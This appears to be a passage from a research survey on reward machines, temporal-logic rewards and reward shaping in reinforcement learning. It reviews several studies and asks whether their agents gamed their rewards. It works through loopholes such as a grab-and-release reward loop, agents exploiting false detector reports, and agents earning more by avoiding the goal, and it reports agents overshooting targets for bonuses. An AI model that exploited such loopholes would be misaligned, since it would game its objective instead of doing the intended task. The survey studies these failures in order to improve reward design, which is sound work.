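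That wouldn't be an agent's best option here, because a random cell is about 5 moves from the green cell and going to the green cell earns roughly 20 per step, but it could be if the prize were smaller. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the potential back when the agent chooses its action, which cancels the distortion. They say they are not looking for the best policy under the shaped reward. Their theorem doesn't cover an ordinary learner that maximises the task reward plus this bonus.

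Enforcing imperfect advice with a shield can greatly reduce the agent's reward. If one start in ten leaves the agent trapped above the wall, ten attempts take about 145 steps (nine of 5 steps and one of 100) and earn 900, or about 6 per step instead of 20. In a cleaning task in the same paper, Jiang and colleagues advised a robot to always keep a human in view, since people tend to leave rubbish. When rubbish also appeared in the corridor, the best policy was to stay there and let the human wander off. The shielded robot followed the human and so missed the best policy, while the shaped robot coped with the bad advice and learned faster at first than one with no shaping.

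The shielded agents satisfied a formula but did the task badly. They were not gaming a reward, because the shield had prevented the intended behavior.

### Paying for progress through an automaton

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2025) gives up the invariance guarantee to reward agents for partial success. It translates a formula into an automaton and assigns each state a distance from completion. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag and 0 with both. Touching the yellow flag leads to a trap state with a distance of 15.

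The basic reward for a transition is the reduction in distance, or 0 if the distance grows. The agent gets this reward only for transitions that the automaton can never reverse, so it can't be rewarded twice for the same progress in an episode. That stops circling, but the reward is still not potential-based. A potential-based reward would penalize the agent for falling into the trap and would cancel the reward for a single flag when the episode ended.

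Kwon and colleagues calculate the consequences for three policies, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 25 steps. A second version of their reward also penalizes the agent for every step on which the automaton's state doesn't change. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the return when the only reward is 1 on completion.

| Policy | Progress reward | Progress reward with waiting penalty | 1 on completion |
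|---|---|---|---|
| Collects a blue flag at step 10, then runs out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Collects both flags, finishing at step 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 0.14 |
| Touches the yellow flag at step 5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

Under the progress reward, the agent gets the highest return by settling for one flag, because it reaches that flag early. With the waiting penalty, it gets the highest return by heading for the forbidden flag, which ends the episode and stops the penalty. Both policies count as gaming when judged by their returns, even though the formula states the task correctly. The designers calculated these results rather than observing them in trained agents. The plain completion reward ranks the policies correctly, and adding a potential-based bonus would have preserved that ranking.

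The remedy is to change the reward during training. Every N episodes, if the agent completes the task too rarely, the method adds a constant θ to the distance of every automaton state except those closer to completion than the policy has reached. With θ = 100, going from one flag to two earns a reward of 101 instead of 1. The policy that collects both flags has a return of 13.85, while the one that stops at a single flag still has a return of 0.39. In effect, the method moves back towards rewarding completion once the agent has learned the first part of the task.

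Kwon and colleagues prove that, with a large enough θ, a finite number of updates produces a reward for which some optimal policy makes the best possible progress. They define a policy's progress by the best automaton state it can reach with nonzero probability, so a policy that completes the task only once in a hundred episodes would satisfy this guarantee.

The experiments used three smaller environments and the HalfCheetah robot. The main baselines were algorithms for reward machines with potential-based shaping, and the experiments included no hand-crafted reward. Each environment had a deterministic version, a noisy version and a version in which the full task was impossible. The performance measures were the completion rate and a test reward of 1 for each sub-goal.

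The adaptive rewards generally did better, most clearly on the impossible tasks. On those tasks, a reward for completion is always 0, and a proper potential adds the same constant to every policy's return. The baselines therefore had no incentive to fetch coffee for an office they couldn't enter, but the test reward gave credit for doing so. Kwon and colleagues also tried giving the reward-machine agents a reward of 1 for each intermediate step. This made the agents worse, but the result is reported only for deterministic versions of two environments.

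In most deterministic environments, the adaptive agents could complete the whole task every time, not just part of it. The method led except in the noisy office, where two of the reward-machine baselines did better at collecting and delivering both coffee and mail. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their agent got stuck fetching coffee from the nearer place, which made the rest of its route longer.

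That could be gaming or a failure to learn, depending on whether the reward had already changed. In a simplified example without the mail, an agent could reach the near coffee in 5 steps and deliver it at step 30, or reach the far coffee in 10 steps and deliver it at step 25. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each stage, the near route has a return of 0.70 and the far route 0.47, so the basic reward favours the worse route. Once the reward for delivery rises to 101, the returns are 5.4 and 8.4, and an agent that still goes to the near coffee hasn't found a better policy available under its own reward. The paper doesn't report the training returns or when the updates took place in those runs.

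## Reward machines against other rewards

Kwon and colleagues tested their adaptive rewards against algorithms built for reward machines, not against a hand-crafted reward. Most experiments with reward machines also lack this comparison. They change the learning algorithm, or how often the agent gets feedback, and keep the task the same. One study compared rewards computed from formulas with rewards that people wrote for each environment, and the hand-written rewards did better on most tasks. Reward machines also depend on a detector to report events, so an agent may earn reward by setting off the detector without doing the task.

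### One reward for every learner

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested whether an agent learns faster if its algorithm can use the structure of the reward machine. In the hardest of their four office tasks, the agent has to fetch coffee and mail in either order and deliver both without stepping on a decoration.

All the methods compared train on the same reward machine, and every agent sees the machine's current state. The baseline is ordinary Q-learning. CRM reuses each step of experience for every state the machine could have been in, so an agent that reaches the office without coffee also learns how to get there when it has the coffee. HRM learns a separate policy for each move between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Over 60 runs, CRM learned faster than the baseline. HRM at first learned faster than CRM, but settled on a worse policy.

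All the agents trained on the same reward machine and were scored by the average reward per step it gave them. Any loophole in that machine was open to all of them, and the better learners would probably have found it first. The experiment therefore measures how quickly agents learn from one reward, but it can't show what they would have done under a different reward for the same task.

HRM is a partial exception, because its lower-level policies have their own reward. Each gets a bonus when the machine reaches the policy's target state, whatever happens next. In another task, the HalfCheetah robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. It completed about nine laps with CRM and about six with HRM. With HRM, the robot ran at full speed until it reached each point, then overshot before it could turn round. Braking early would have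 delayed the bonus and so reduced its discounted value. Overshooting therefore earned more lower-level reward, but the robot completed fewer laps. By the test of returns, the lower-level policies gamed the reward that HRM gave them.

### Stacking blocks from camera images

Camacho, Varley and colleagues, in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021), varied both the reward and what the agent could see. A simulated robot arm with an overhead view of a table had to stack one red block on another. The researchers built the reward machine from demonstrations, using hard-coded detectors for facts such as whether the gripper held a block. They trained four agents with the same basic algorithm, deep Q-learning, and compared their success rates.

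| Agent | Reward | Sees the machine's state |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 at the goal | No |
| DQN(RS) | Shaped reward from the machine | No |
| DQN(AS) | 1 at the goal | Yes |
| DQRM | Shaped reward from the machine | Yes |

The shaped reward is potential-based, so it has the same optimal policies as the reward of 1 at the goal. A state that is d moves from the goal has a potential of γ^d. With a discount factor of 0.7, two blocks on the table are two moves from the goal and have a potential of 0.49. Picking one up gives a reward of 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0. Trying to place a block with an empty gripper leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147.

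DQN(RS) often confused picking with placing. With both blocks on the table, it valued the best pick at −0.073 and the best place at −0.090, although the correct values were 0 and −0.147. The wrong action would have earned less of the reward the agent was trained on, so this was a failure to learn rather than specification gaming.

In one variation, the blocks changed colour whenever the gripper held one. DQN(RS) then learned as well as DQRM, with no change to its reward. On the original task, the reward machine had helped mainly by indicating which stage the agent had reached, and the colour change gave the agent the same information. On a longer task, putting three blocks in their bins, DQRM needed 2,000 training steps to learn a good policy. DQN(RS) needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and DQN(AS) never learned a good policy.

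No agent was trained on a separately written dense reward, such as one based on the distance between gripper and block. The two rewards favoured the same policies, so the comparison gives little evidence about gaming.

### Reward machines written by a language model

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had a language model write the reward machines, citing loopholes in hand-crafted dense rewards as one reason. In most of their experiments, GPT-4o wrote the machine, the Python code for its detectors and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticised the draft, and a person could step in. The critic's instructions include checking that the reward sizes leave no room for reward hacking.

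The experiments don't include the kind of reward that the paper warns about. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, comes with a dense reward, but the researchers replaced it with a sparse reward for success. They trained one agent on the sparse reward alone and another on the sparse reward plus the reward machine's. They made similar comparisons in grid worlds and in a Minecraft-like world where the agent had to mine a diamond, with three training runs for each condition.

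On three long grid-world tasks, the agent with the reward machine earned nearly the maximum reward while the others made no progress. Performance was measured by the task's own reward or success rate, which the language model didn't write. For one of these tasks, with two keys and two locked doors, the paper plots the machine's reward and the success rate together. The machine's reward rose first, and success rose sharply once the agent had learned the whole sequence. If the agent had found a way to collect the machine's reward without finishing the task, success would have stayed low.

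On Meta-World, agents trained with the first reward machine grasped the object but didn't move it to its destination. Once again, a person had to tune the rewards after watching agents learn, this time by rescaling them. Creus Castanver and colleagues call the problem a local minimum, which suggests a failure to learn, but they don't report the original values. Under the values they do report, an arm holding the object can earn another 2.30 from the machine by finishing the task and loses 0.40 if it drops the object. If we ignore second attempts and discounting, trying to finish is worthwhile when it succeeds more than about 15% of the time. If the original rewards for progress were smaller, holding still could have been the better choice, in which case the agents had gamed the first machine.

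The printed machine also contains a loop that gives a net reward:

| Event | Move in the machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper comes near the object | Start to near | 0.20 |
| Gripper grasps the object | Near to holding | 0.40 |
| Gripper loses the object | Holding to start | −0.40 |
| Whole loop | | 0.20 |

An arm that kept grabbing and releasing the object would earn 0.20 per round. Without discounting, twelve rounds would earn 2.40, more than the 2.30 for finishing, though the task's own reward for success would raise the number of rounds needed. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless three-step loop would be worth about 6.4 and an endless ten-step loop about 1.7, so the exploit's value depends on how quickly the arm can regrasp. A penalty of 0.60 for dropping the object would remove the gain from looping.

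The paper says that none of its machines has a loop with a positive total reward, and its argument that the machines preserve the best policy relies on this. The paper doesn't report any agent using the loop. The flaw is the same as in the bicycle reward, because the agent can gain more reward by regaining progress than it lost by losing that progress.

### Monitors against hand-written rewards

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) compares agents trained with three different rewards on each of 12 standard tasks. One was the environment's hand-written reward. The other two came from monitors, which are closely related to reward machines and read the agent's states to output a reward at every step.

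A Boolean monitor treats each proposition as true or false, while a quantitative monitor gives it a value from 0 to 1, so a cart halfway to its goal scores 0.5. The quantitative monitor combines these values by the same minimum and maximum rules as robustness, applied to the episode so far. The monitor multiplies each formula's value by a weight and adds the results, so the designer still has to choose the weights. For the cart-pole, the weights are 2 for reaching the goal position and staying there, and 4 for keeping the pole balanced.

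Adalat and Belardinelli evaluated the agents with a task-completion score, which they computed at the end of each episode and hid from the agents. The table gives the average score over training as a percentage, so it reflects both how fast the agents learned and how well they performed by the end.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
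| Cart-pole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

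The hand-written reward came first on nine tasks. The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one on every task except Frozen Lake. The evaluation metric was biased towards the monitors because it used some of the same measurements. On the cart-pole, the metric averaged the position and balance scores that the quantitative monitor used to compute its reward, yet the hand-written reward still won by 11 points.

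The large gap on Island Navigation may be a case of gaming. The agent has to cross a small island to a goal without stepping into the water. Both monitors use the same three clauses: always stay out of the water (weight 100), eventually reach the goal (50) and a time penalty (−1). The time penalty applies at every step, so by the same rule the 100 does too, and each dry step earns a net 99. Reaching the goal adds 50 but ends the episode.

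With the learner's discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal in five steps gives a return of about 438, while staying dry for all 100 steps without going to the goal gives about 990. Each formula is sensible for the task, but the monitors' combined reward is higher for staying away from the goal because the weighted sum lets safe steps make up for never arriving.

The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, because different behavior can produce the same score and the paper doesn't describe what the agents did. The judge gives 0 for drowning and otherwise measures how close the agent is to the goal, with 12 squares as the greatest distance. An agent would score about 76% if it always stayed dry and stopped just under three squares from the goal, or if it reached the goal in 76% of episodes and drowned in the rest.

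Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, is one of the few tasks where the quantitative monitor beat the hand-written reward. The judge scores the car's final position, from 0% at position −1.2 to 100% at the flag, at position 0.5. The bottom of the valley is at about −0.5, so a car that never moved would score about 41%. All three averages are within five points of that, so the monitor's higher score probably doesn't mean many more cars reached the flag.

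The quantitative reward for this task also favours stopping short of the flag. Its "eventually" clause depends on the car's best position so far, so a car that has got 90% of the way earns 45 from the clause on every remaining step, while reaching the flag earns 50 once and ends the episode. The quantitative reward for Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip to a target height, has a similar flaw. Its agents scored 94.8%, which suggests that most of them finished anyway.

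The printed specification for Frozen Lake gives "always avoid the holes" a weight of −10, whereas the one for Island Navigation gives its equivalent clause +100. Under the printed weight, the Frozen Lake agent loses 10 for every step on which it has *not* fallen in, so falling in early would reduce its losses. The text says that the clause penalises falling, so the wrong sign may appear only in the paper. This mistake is easy to make in a formal specification, and the logic does not prevent it.

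On Cliff Walking, Adalat and Belardinelli considered rewarding the agent for its distance to the goal, but this didn't improve on true-or-false labels, so they used those for both monitors. They suspect that the squares around the holes offered so much reward that the agent spent its time exploring there.

Three of the tasks come from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds and test for unsafe exploration and harmful side effects. The suite also includes environments designed to test for reward gaming, but this experiment doesn't use them.

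### Setting off the detector

If a reward machine's labelling function reports an event that didn't happen, the machine moves to its next state and gives the reward for that event. The simulated hand that hovered in front of a camera exploited this kind of error in human judges, and an agent can also exploit it in a labelling function that is a piece of code or a trained classifier.

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when the detector reports that a block is in its tray. The detector wrongly reports this on 2% of steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false report in 100 steps is

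1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

An agent that stands still for 100 steps gets the reward in 87% of episodes. If an honest attempt takes 20 steps and a failed attempt ends the episode, the attempt has to succeed a little more than 80% of the time to earn more than standing still, even counting the chance of a false report along the way. An agent that succeeds less often earns more by standing still, so standing still counts as gaming.

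Reward machines that require longer sequences of events are harder to complete by chance. If a machine requires three events in order, and each has an independent 2% chance of being falsely detected at each step, an idle agent completes the sequence within 100 steps about 32% of the time.

A real detector, though, is more likely to fail in particular situations, such as when the gripper's shadow falls across the tray, and these errors are easier to exploit than independent ones. If the detector always fails in 2% of situations and never in the others, a tester who samples situations at random will measure the same 98% accuracy, but an agent that learns to cast the shadow will get the reward every time. Because training pushes the agent toward situations that give reward, the detector's accuracy on other trajectories is a poor guide to its accuracy on the agent's own.

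Some of the detectors in *ARM-FM* show how such errors can arise. In the task with two locked doors, the code for "entered the goal room" checks only whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid, and a comment in the code describes this as an example check. If the goal room doesn't fill exactly those columns, the agent can get the 0.30 reward in the wrong place. In another task, where a ball blocks a door, the machine gives 0.20 for picking up the ball, whether or not the agent then moves it out of the way. Agents learned both tasks, so these shortcuts did no visible harm. Creus Castanver and colleagues also had a language model check the machines and detectors that various models wrote for 1,000 tasks. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and one model was better at writing machines than at writing their detectors.

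Researchers have also trained agents without a reliable labelling function, as in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). According to Li, Klassen and colleagues in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), this line of work has depended on a reward from outside the agent. If that reward is correct, a false label can mislead the agent about which stage of the task it has reached, but it can't give the agent any reward. In that case, an agent that tries to place a block it isn't holding has failed to learn rather than gamed its reward.

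*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains an agent without an external reward. The agent first learns a labelling function from a fixed set of labelled trajectories, then receives a task as a reward machine and computes its own reward from the learned labels. It also learns to estimate how close it is to making each proposition true or false, and uses these estimates to compute a potential-based bonus. A false label can therefore both give the agent reward and move the reward machine to its next stage.

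The researchers use the true labelling function only to evaluate the agents. As in the setting of Skalse and colleagues, there is a proxy reward and a true reward, which here differ only in their detectors. A return that rose under the learned labels and fell under the true ones would show that the agent was exploiting a detector. Li, Klassen and colleagues report that 350 labelled trajectories were enough for their agents to carry out complex robot-arm tasks, including behaviour that never appeared in the training data. Any errors in the learned labels didn't prevent this, but the agents' success doesn't show how often the detector was wrong, or whether an agent trained for longer would have learned to exploit its errors.

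## Experiments on the people who write goals and rewards

The results of comparing rewards depend partly on how well each reward was written. Li and colleagues, for example, wrote both the robot arm's formulas and the distance rewards used for comparison. A few experiments have studied the people who write goals and rewards. Practitioners often wrote rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, but people also made many mistakes with goals and temporal-logic formulas.

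### Four numbers for a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps to move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true measure of performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

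A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows a sparse reward that matches the true measure exactly and a reward that one study participant wrote.

| State of the agent | Sparse reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

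The participant's ranking of the four states from worst to best seems sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is 9 steps away. An agent that walks there, eats for 10 steps until it gets thirsty, and walks back earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 in 28 steps. If it stays at the water for those 28 steps and is thirsty on a tenth of them, it earns about 4.8. The trip also requires luck, because about six times in ten the agent would get thirsty before it reached the food. Under the true measure, the trip scores 10 and staying at the water scores 0.

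### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues first tested whether a reward that works well with one learner also works with another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed a setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11, so the rankings were nearly unrelated.

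Part of the discount factor's effect may come from changing which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.5, a meal 9 steps away is worth only 0.002 of its full value. The learning rate can't change which policy is best, so its effect is better evidence that rewards suit particular learners.

Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written by hand. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. One reward kept agents fed for about 46 steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. The researchers had chosen this reward because the gap was so large, so they repeated the test with 30 new runs. The gap was smaller but still large, with agents fed for about 28 steps with DDQN and 3 with A2C.

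A hand-crafted reward borrowed from earlier work may therefore do badly in a comparison because it was tuned for a different learner. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh borrowed their quadrotor reward from earlier work. Logical rewards could have the same problem, since people also choose their scales, constants and weights by watching agents learn, but Booth and colleagues didn't test logical rewards.

### Thirty practitioners

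Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The participants came from four US research universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour, and those who produced the ten best agents would receive a bonus.

To check the submitted rewards, the researchers used value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy without trial and error. They called a reward valid if this policy kept the agent fed for as long as the sparse reward's policy did. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. Only 14 remained valid when the two were in opposite corners, so 16 people, or 53%, had failed to specify the task. Because the check doesn't involve learning, poor learning can't explain these failures. A good enough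 learner would have gamed the invalid rewards. However, the check used each participant's own discount factor, so some rewards may have failed because of that choice instead of the four numbers.

The most common mistake was the one shown in the table. In their spoken comments, 83% of participants described ranking states by how good they were, while only 30% considered how reward would add up over time. One participant who did consider this noted that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Yet the paper lists this participant's reward for that state as 0.5, and under the best policy for that reward, the agent stays at the water when the food is far away.

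Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. They tried about four rewards each. The food and water moved whenever a participant trained a new agent, so a flawed reward could seem to work in a test where the two were close together.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the person had tried and rejected did clearly better than the final one with any of three standard algorithms. The figure of 15 is less secure because they didn't check whether the final reward had done better with the participant's own algorithm. Someone who simply chose a poor reward would also count.

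The paper suggests that the added structure of reward machines might help people write better rewards. For this task, though, a machine that gives 1 for every fed step is the sparse reward, which participants could already write with four numbers. A temporal-logic formula would fit the task worse. "Always eventually fed" is true of any 200-step episode that ends with the agent fed, even if the agent was hungry until then.

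### Goals and rewards from people without AI expertise

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2025) compared two ways of telling a robot what to do. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and the robot would make them true in as few steps as possible. A reward was a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. The tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks and driving a passenger in a car that needed charging.

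In the main study, 15 people watched a video of each task and wrote both a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Another 15 saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. Most had never taken an AI course. The order of goals and rewards varied between participants, so practice should not have favoured either. The researchers later ran two variants of the writing task.

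| Study | Participants | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Writing, with videos that showed facts becoming false | 5 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Writing, suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 42 of 45 | 41 of 45 |

Neither goals nor rewards consistently led to fewer misspecifications, and people rarely misread either, with similar error rates for both. Goals were easier to write. In the main study, participants took an average of 82 seconds to write goals and 149 seconds to write rewards, and they rated the mental demand at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards on a scale of 0 to 20.

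Goals scored low in the main study mostly because people included facts that had been true along the way but were false by the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had already put it down. (The paper's table labels the wrong goals as incomplete, but according to its text, most contained added facts.) When the videos showed facts becoming false, the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%. Only five people took part in that variant, but the change is far larger than any difference between goals and rewards.

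Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, found the same mistake in an online study of 409 people. One group programmed a simulated household robot by stating only goals and giving each a high, medium or low priority. The software turned each priority into a reward, and nobody in the study wrote numerical rewards. About 60% of this group's programs were correct, and 34% of the faulty ones listed a goal for every step instead of the final outcome. Among participants who gave the robot step-by-step instructions, 72% of programs were correct.

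These goal mistakes would seldom produce gaming. A robot can't hold a suitcase and have put it down at the same time, so it fails visibly and the author knows something is wrong. The mistake that Booth and colleagues found is harder to notice, because the agent has a policy that earns plenty of reward. That mistake was unlikely to appear in *Goals vs. Rewards* because, as Rani and colleagues note, agents in their tasks couldn't get stuck in loops. Their finding that people write goals and rewards about equally well may not extend to tasks where an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly.

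### From goals to formulas

A goal is the simplest kind of temporal-logic formula. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), which introduced SPECTRL, gives "eventually reach state q" as a basic example of what the logic can express. The research on goals is therefore only partly relevant to logical rewards, because it doesn't test whether people can use "always" and "until" or nest operators.

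Temporal logic could make the suitcase mistake harmless. The goal "Eventually hold the suitcase, and after that eventually put it down at the door" describes the steps as many participants wanted to, and a robot can satisfy it. But the extra operators also give people who write goals new ways to make mistakes.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate English sentences into linear temporal logic. Students who had taken classes on the logic got 47% of the formulas wrong in each of two rounds. Researchers with some experience of it, most of whom worked on formal methods, got 28% wrong. These rates probably overstate how often people err in ordinary work, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had already exposed misunderstandings and asked participants not to use software to check what their formulas meant.

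The most common error was to leave out an "always". In the robot arm's task, the formula would become

◇□(g < 0.2) ∧ (o > 0.3)

Without its temporal operator, the second condition applies only to the first step. An arm that starts clear of the obstacle and then goes straight through it therefore satisfies this formula. It gets the same robustness as an arm that takes the detour and finishes equally close to the goal, so taking the shortcut is the weaker form of gaming.

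Reading a formula back is also an unreliable check. When Greenman and colleagues had researchers translate formulas into English, the researchers got 15% of them wrong. *STL* (2023), short for "surprisingly tricky logic", tested how well people could validate a system from its temporal-logic specification. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are.

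These error rates can't be compared with the 53% figure for invalid rewards in the study by Booth and colleagues, because the tasks, participants and scoring all differed. A limited literature search found no study in which people wrote both a temporal-logic formula and a reward for the same task and researchers then trained agents on both. Rani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared how well people use goals and rewards, and they list reward machines among the methods that future work should compare.

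### The author's tools

How well someone writes a reward also depends on the help they get. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had watched pairs of landings and chosen the better one in each. After every change of weights, all participants saw the return of each landing, so they could check whether their reward agreed with the expert's choices. Six also saw a score, from −1 to 1, that summarised the agreement across all pairs.

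Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on the final rewards. Agents touched down on the landing pad in 63% of episodes if the reward's author had seen the score and in 20% if not. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few authors. The standard error for the five people without the score was also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. Still, the 43-point difference came from a score that only summarized information everyone already had. By comparison, the expert reward and HPRS differed by 19 points on the lander task of Berducci and colleagues, which had an obstacle and a different measure of success.

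One author's attempts can vary just as widely. The system *Eureka* uses a language model to write reward functions, trains agents on them and revises the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows a run in which the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. An experiment that compares one formula with one hand-crafted reward could therefore get either result, depending on which attempt the author used, even if it balanced authors between the two conditions.

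A benchmark's own reward is at least written by someone with no stake in the comparison, but it may also have loopholes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also examined the rewards that ship with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. The researchers trained agents on rewards written by language models and evaluated them with the benchmark's rewards. Of 67 trained policies, 9 scored above 75% on walking and crawling, and the two raters, both authors of the paper, judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

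## The cases side by side: definitions of gaming and exploits found

The experiments described so far used different judges and different ideas of gaming, so simply adding up their results would mislead. The table lists the main ones in which researchers trained agents. (A dash leaves the number of runs open and doesn't mean a single run.)

| Study | What differed between the arms | Judge | Runs | Behaviour |
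|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, robot arm | Robustness of a formula; discrete reward; distance reward | The formula's robustness | 4 | Scored; one failure with the toaster described briefly |
| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | STL reward; hand-crafted reward | Time the pole stayed up; reward | Several, number not given | Scored |
| Singh and Saha | Five versions of robustness | Robustness, distance, safety, the benchmark's own reward | 100 test episodes per agent | Scored; two odd swimmers described |
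| Krsmanović and Finkbeiner | Behavior tree; four other formal methods; 1 on completion | Whether the formula held | 20 | Scored; failures traced to parts of the task |
| Berducci and colleagues | Expert reward; five rewards computed from requirements | A metric built from the same requirements | 10 | Scored; haste and caution described in general terms |
| Randløv and Alstrøm | First version of a hand-crafted reward | The researchers | — | Described |
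| Yadav and colleagues | Hand-crafted reward with and without a repaired bonus | Success and route length | — | Described |
| Jiang and colleagues | Potential from a formula; potential written by hand; shield; no shaping | The task's own reward | 100 | Scored |
| Kwon and colleagues | Adaptive automaton reward; reward machines with shaping | Completion; 1 per sub-goal | — | Scored; one poor route explained |
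| Toro Icarte and colleagues | Learning algorithm only | The shared reward machine | 60 in the office tasks | Scored; overshooting described |
| Camacho and colleagues | Goal reward or shaped reward, with or without the machine's state | Success rate | — | Scored; confusion of picking with placing described |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Task reward alone; task reward plus a reward machine | The task's own reward or success rate | 3 | Scored; one stalled grasp described |
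| Adalat and Belardinelli | Hand-written reward; two kinds of monitor | A hidden completion score | — | Scored |
| Booth and colleagues | Rewards written by different people | Steps on which the agent is fed | 30 authors | Described, from calculated policies |
| Muslimani and colleagues | Whether the author saw an agreement score | Landings on the pad | 11 authors | Scored |

Only five of these studies compare a logical reward or bonus with a hand-crafted reward that guides the agent along the way: those by Li, Balakrishnan, Berducci, Jiang, Adalat and their co-authors. The evaluation measures used by Li (a robustness score), Berducci (a separate metric) and Adalat (a completion score) tend to favour the logical arms. Balakrishnan's measure, the time a pole stays up, tends to favour the hand-crafted arm, and Jiang's favours neither.

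Rare exploits may not have appeared in the limited number of training runs in each study. If an exploit appears in one run out of ten on average, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in three runs and a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten.

Formulas and reward machines appear together in the table because a formula can often be translated into a reward machine. *LTL and Beyond* (2019) shows how to do this automatically for specifications in linear temporal logic and other formal languages. A faithful translation preserves any mistake in the formula. But an experimental arm with a reward machine may differ from the arm it is compared with in more than reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward machine represents the structure of a reward and isn't in itself a shaping method. Letting the learner see the machine's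 state has at least three uses, including shaping. In Camacho's block-stacking task, seeing that state helped more than the change of reward did.

### Four ways to treat gaming

Several papers mention reward hacking as a reason to use logic but measure something else, so their stated motives are not evidence of what their agents did. Li and colleagues use the term for the designer's difficulty in getting a complex specification into a reward function. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh use it for an agent that exploits its reward, which is closer to the usual meaning. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite loopholes in dense rewards. Other papers give different reasons for using logic. *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* cites the long trial and error behind hand-crafted rewards, and Singh and Saha cite the difficulty of designing a reward for a complicated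 system.

Li's robot arm study and the behavior-tree study measure how well the agents satisfied the formula. The follow-up by Li, Ma and Belta also defines reward hacking in terms of the formula. This approach does not distinguish agents that found a loophole from agents that never learned the task. It also counts an agent that exploits a mistake in the formula as fully successful.

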